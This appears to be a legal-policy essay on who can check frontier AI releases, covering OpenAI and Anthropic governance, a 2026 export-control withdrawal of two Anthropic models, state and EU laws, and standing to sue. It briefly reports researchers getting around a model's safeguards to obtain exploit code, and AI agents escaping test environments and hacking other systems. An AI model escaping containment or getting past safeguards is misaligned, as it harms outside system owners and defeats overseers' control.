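Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. An ordinary company's directors may consider its customers' safety, but mainly because it affects the company's value.

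The duty to balance is weak. Suppose a PBC's directors must decide whether to launch a companion chatbot that would earn $500 million a year and might make some lonely teenagers worse off. They could legally launch, delay or cancel it, as long as they had informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

The teenagers and their parents could not sue over the balance, because under Delaware's corporation law directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in it. Section 367 allows only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares to bring that claim. The Foundation's stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so 2 percent would have cost about $10 billion. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so it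 will fall to $2 million if OpenAI lists its shares.

Few investors with $10 billion in a company will sue to make it earn less. The Foundation is an exception because it has a mission to protect and owns far more than 2 percent. But most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing over their own decisions. The nonprofit's survival matters because the attorneys general supervise it and can press it to act. Under the December 2024 plan, the public would have depended on the shareholders alone.

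### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a PBC, but no charity controls it. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and the number grows in stages to a majority of the board. Its choices include Reed Hastings, the cofounder of Netflix.

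| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects a number that grows to a majority, and shareholders elect the rest |
| Power over a single release | The committee can halt it | The trust has no direct power |
| Who can weaken the arrangement | The Foundation, after notice to the attorneys general | A large enough majority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent |
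| Who can enforce it | The attorneys general | Anthropic, and groups of large long-term shareholders |

Anthropic's trust is more independent of the company than OpenAI's Foundation is, because its trustees choose directors other than themselves. But it works more slowly. A trustee alarmed by a model due out next week could only persuade the directors, or replace some of them later. No public official has an agreement with Anthropic like Bonta's with OpenAI. The shareholders who can enforce the trust may be the people whose profits it restrains.

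### Doubts about OpenAI's safeguards

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen slightly overstated the case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. D'Angelo is the only director from that time who still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy. The episode shows that a board with full legal control can still be unable to use it against the staff and investors the company depends on.

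Kolter's later testimony about delays partly answers Weissman's criticism. But delaying a release by a few weeks is much easier than cancelling it, and the public can't tell whether the committee has ever held out against strong resistance from management.

The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to add a second such director, and the California version requires that person to have been a Foundation director already in October 2025. Christiano joined both boards, so his appointment does not satisfy either version. The OpenAI Foundation announced that the banker Robin Vince and the entrepreneur David Vélez had also joined both. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on keeping their duties separate, but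 the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor speed. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant could bias the committee's release decisions. The campaign also doubts that part-time directors can oversee thousands of engineers without their own staff.

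Investors can remove directors too, by a two-thirds shareholder vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. While the Foundation holds 26 percent of the votes, removing a director against its wishes would take about nine in ten of the remaining votes. The Foundation's protection will shrink if OpenAI issues many more shares.

The attorneys general had interests of their own. The California agreement opens with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs, growth and tax payments in the state, and commits the company to keeping its headquarters there, subject to its directors' duties. Those are proper concerns for a state official but have little to do with protecting humanity from unsafe AI. Public Citizen had asked both officials to reject the plan, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit business since at least November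 2023.

The main argument for the settlement is that a lawsuit to block the restructuring might have failed. A federal judge had called a central question in Musk's case a toss-up. Losing would have left the attorneys general with nothing, whereas the settlement kept the Foundation in charge of appointments and put the committee's powers in writing. Even Hedley, who had urged the officials to block the plan, saw "silver linings" in the safety provisions, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. The Foundation also gained financially, since its stake grew from what was reportedly about 2 percent in 2023. But it gave up its right to all profits above investors' caps, and OpenAI has not published enough about the warrant for outsiders to judge whether the exchange was fair.

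The settlement weakens the nonprofit, which used to control OpenAI's whole business and now controls mainly safety decisions and appointments. It still provides a stronger check than an ordinary company has, because a committee of about five people with access to confidential test results can stop a dangerous release in days, which no court could do. The committee is most likely to act when the danger is plain and a short delay would fix it. If it approved a model that it should have stopped, the attorneys general would probably find out only after the release and would then have to persuade a judge. The federal government used a faster method in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

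## Governments and the general public: the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

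### Nineteen days offline

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the trouble began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

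| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce imposes the license requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
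| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the weakness made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government published no technical evidence against them.

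Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

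In a June 30 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited these commitments as the basis for lifting the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The commitments include working with the government on how to release future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement. In less than three weeks, the department had used a veto and then exchanged it for notice of later releases and conditions on them.

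Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had no legal right to stop the release. The letter came after a US company approached senior officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A member of the public with the same evidence would have been much less likely to reach anyone who could act on it within three days.

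### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The department normally uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, and it does not publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

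The letter cited two rules. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, in Commerce's regulations, lets the department require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second rule is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian programmer or a British safety researcher.

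A harder problem for Commerce is whether a user who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let someone run a copy. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

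Commerce's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on millions of another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak because the same regulations let companies give foreign nationals in the United States a compiled program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein considers Commerce's authority plausible, at least for particular dangerous answers. An answer containing working attack code might count as controlled technology, but that would not obviously justify a ban on every answer.

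### Could Anthropic have contested the order?

Anthropic had standing because the order named it and caused it to lose customers, but it would have struggled to find a cause of action. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's authority or lacks a reasonable basis. Congress exempted most decisions under the export control statute from that kind of review.

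The remaining option is to claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In 2020 Commerce restricted exports to a Chinese textile company that it accused of using forced labor. The company sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected its claim in July 2022. Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, explained that the agency must have violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", and that an ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough. Judges also give the executive extra deference on national security, and the court said that such claims rarely succeed.

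Under that test, Anthropic's good argument about the word "export" might well have failed, because the statute does not clearly say that remote access is exempt. The pending House bill would not have helped much either, because the textile company had also pointed to a bill that would have given Commerce the power it was already using, and the court refused to draw any conclusion from it. Judge Katsas also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic in the Pentagon supply chain case.

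Anthropic would have had a better chance with a constitutional claim that the government was punishing it for its views. In March a California judge had found that theory likely to succeed against the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But the government could point to the Amazon report as an independent reason for acting.

Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute. Negotiation was also quicker than litigation. The models were back after 19 days, whereas the supply chain suit that Anthropic filed in March produced its main California ruling only in late August.

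A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada lost access to Fable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export control statute. Legion probably had standing, because its lost work is a concrete injury and Anthropic's shutdown was a predictable result of the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judge nothing to order, though Legion could reply that the department might impose them again.

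### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners that it had identified to the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The June 2 executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, but Anthropic had just lost two products overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

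A request is also harder to challenge than an order. OpenAI would have had to argue that the request was really a threat, and a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had to show that the government was responsible for the company's choice of launch date. The administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear even which models the framework covers. In October the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

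There is a reasonable case for acting this way in an emergency, since officials should not have to wait for a trial if a model really could help strangers break into power grids. But nobody outside the government can check whether there was an emergency, and the same secrecy makes it hard to challenge a decision to leave a dangerous model on the market.

### Who enforces the laws on frontier developers

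California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These laws mostly require a developer to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, and they leave enforcement to officials.

| Law | Effective | Enforcer | Can a private person sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general | No |
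| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Probably the attorney general | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | Not under the Act itself |

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue to have a court impose them. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the law's stricter duties begin. Members of the public may report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they cannot make anyone act on the report.

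The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right of action. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the others by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which may give outsiders better information. When an Illinois statute doesn't mention private suits, the state's courts rarely infer a right to bring one. In *Fisher v. Lexington Health Care* (1999), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to let nursing home employees sue for retaliation under a law written to protect residents.

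None of the state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The European Commission has more power over developers. It can demand documents, test a model, fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A business that builds products on someone else's model has an express right to file a complaint with the EU's AI Office, but a user of the model does not.

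Consumer organizations may also be able to contest a deployment under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which covers the AI Act and lets approved groups ask national courts to stop violations that harm consumers collectively. A group might argue, for example, that a chatbot provider skipped a required safety assessment. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a claim over general-purpose models, since the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on them.

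### What whistleblowers gain

Employees often know about a danger before any official does. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or an internal investigator about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

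An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask a judge for an early order protecting her. She needs to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The Meta employees who lost their jobs did not have this advantage.

But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing these risks. An engineer on another team who noticed falsified test results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York and Illinois also have general laws that protect employees who report substantial dangers to public safety, and EU law protects people who report violations of the AI Act. These laws protect the person who reports, but an official decides what happens to the model.

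### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of the EU's powers may concern Anthropic and OpenAI. Both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked each company how it contains and tests its models. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

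Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the tests. The exemption covers work on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could say that a test that ended in someone else's computer system took place in the real world, though presumably neither company intended that. The owners of the hacked systems cannot make the Commission investigate, but they have already been harmed, so they could sue for their losses under ordinary national or state law.

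### Suing over a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Suppose someone believes that the next frontier model could help terrorists make a pandemic virus, or could itself escape human control, and asks a US federal court to stop its release. Under the *Lujan* test, she needs a concrete and imminent injury of her own. Her fear looks like a generalized grievance, a complaint everyone shares equally, such as an objection that the government is breaking the law. Federal courts leave those to elections and legislatures. But in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that a harm can be widely shared and still concrete, as when a single accident injures thousands of people. So she should not be denied standing just because everyone else faces the same risk of death.

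Imminence is the bigger obstacle. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let US agencies monitor foreigners abroad. They talked regularly with people the agencies were likely to watch, and some had begun traveling overseas to speak in person. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they lacked standing because a future injury must be "certainly impending". The money they spent on precautions did not give them standing, because otherwise anyone could gain it by spending money to avoid an imagined harm.

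The majority said the plaintiffs' claim rested on five guesses: that the government would target their contacts, rely on this particular law, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the messages, and capture the plaintiffs' own communications. If each step had a 50 percent chance, all five would have about a 3 percent chance of happening. The Court did not calculate a probability, and it acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as grounds for standing.

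### A risk of 1 in 200,000

A much smaller number had been enough for standing seven years earlier. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The group needed at least one member with standing.

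The experts put a person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000 or, on the EPA's figures, 1 in 129,000. The group had nearly half a million members. Taking that as 490,000, the two estimates imply about 2.5 and 3.8 cases among them. The federal appeals court in Washington inferred that two to four members would develop skin cancer because of the rule and found that the group had standing. The group then lost on the merits.

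*Clapper* and this case are easier to reconcile than they appear from the numbers alone. The *Clapper* plaintiffs needed a judge to guess what officials would decide about surveillance. The cancer estimate in this case rested on chemistry and medical statistics, and the two sides' experts were within a factor of two of each other.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Experts on AI disagree much more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent.

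Suppose a group with 490,000 members sues to stop one release, and stopping it would remove a thousandth of the total risk. That fraction is made up, since nobody knows how to measure the real one.

| | Ozone rule, lower estimate | One AI release, superforecasters | One AI release, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 260,000 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| Average number of members harmed | 2.5 | 1.9 | 15 |
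| Chance that any member is harmed | About 91 percent | About 1 in 260,000 | About 1 in 33,000 |

In the first two rows, the AI case looks at least as good as the ozone case, but the last row is very different. Skin cancers occur more or less independently, so among half a million members somebody will almost certainly fall ill. Extinction would kill all the members or none, so adding members does not raise the chance that at least one is harmed. On the superforecasters' figure, a judge could be more than 99.999 percent sure that the release would harm nobody in the group.

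Later cases make standing harder to establish for both kinds of plaintiff. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an environmental group could not rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would be harmed. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has since required plaintiffs to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

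A plaintiff could fairly answer that a tiny chance of killing everyone matters more than a near certainty of a few treatable cancers. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a climate case, the Supreme Court wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". But the Court was deciding whether a state could sue, and it gave states special treatment, so a state attorney general would be a better plaintiff than a private citizen.

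The defendant would also argue that stopping one release changes little. Anthropic's defense of Fable in June, that other companies' models could do the same things, would support this argument. If it is true, a court order against one developer might not reduce the danger, and the plaintiff would fail the requirement that a ruling would probably help her.

Even if a judge accepted all the numbers, the plaintiff would still have to identify a law that had been broken. The environmental group could use the Clean Air Act, which lets people ask an appeals court to review EPA rules, but no federal statute lets a private person ask a court to review the release of an AI model. The Administrative Procedure Act applies to agencies, not companies, and a court can order an agency to act only where the law requires a specific step. The June executive order makes testing voluntary, so no agency has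 a duty to block a release. State public nuisance law covers threats to public safety, but a private plaintiff usually has to suffer a harm different in kind from everyone else's, and extinction would harm everyone in the same way.

### Employees who petitioned

People who work at AI companies understand the risk better but have little more power to stop a release. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They addressed the government because they had no right to negotiate over releases with their employers. A union would change little, since the decision to launch a product is normally a permissive subject of bargaining, which an employer can refuse to negotiate.

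Federal labor law protects employees, with or without a union, when they act together over their working conditions, including by appealing to legislators. It would probably cover a letter about whether AI will take the signers' own jobs, but it might not cover one about danger to the public. It doesn't protect supervisors. A worried OpenAI employee can take her evidence to the safety committee that the attorneys general required the company to keep, but the committee doesn't have to act on it.

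### Subscribers who object to slowing down

Consumers have a clearer cause of action when they want AI development to go faster. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety.

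US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and lets anyone whose business or property is harmed sue for three times the loss. Overpaying for a subscription counts as a loss. If an agreement made a $20 monthly plan worth $2 less, a subscriber would lose $24 in a year and could claim $72, and a million subscribers could claim $72 million. Antitrust law also allows injunctions against threatened losses, so a court could in principle order the companies to stop coordinating.

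The subscribers still face serious obstacles. They need facts pointing to an agreement, and similar public statements by four executives are weak evidence of one. Asking the government to regulate is generally immune from antitrust liability, even when competitors do it together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since September, so the subscribers would struggle to show that they lost anything.

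If the companies did agree to delay a dangerous model, safety might not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Developers could argue that a temporary delay for testing differs from a ban on price competition, and courts do allow reasonable safety standards. But a subscriber who wants the next model sooner can get a hearing over a $24 loss, while someone who fears that the same model will kill her has no federal claim.
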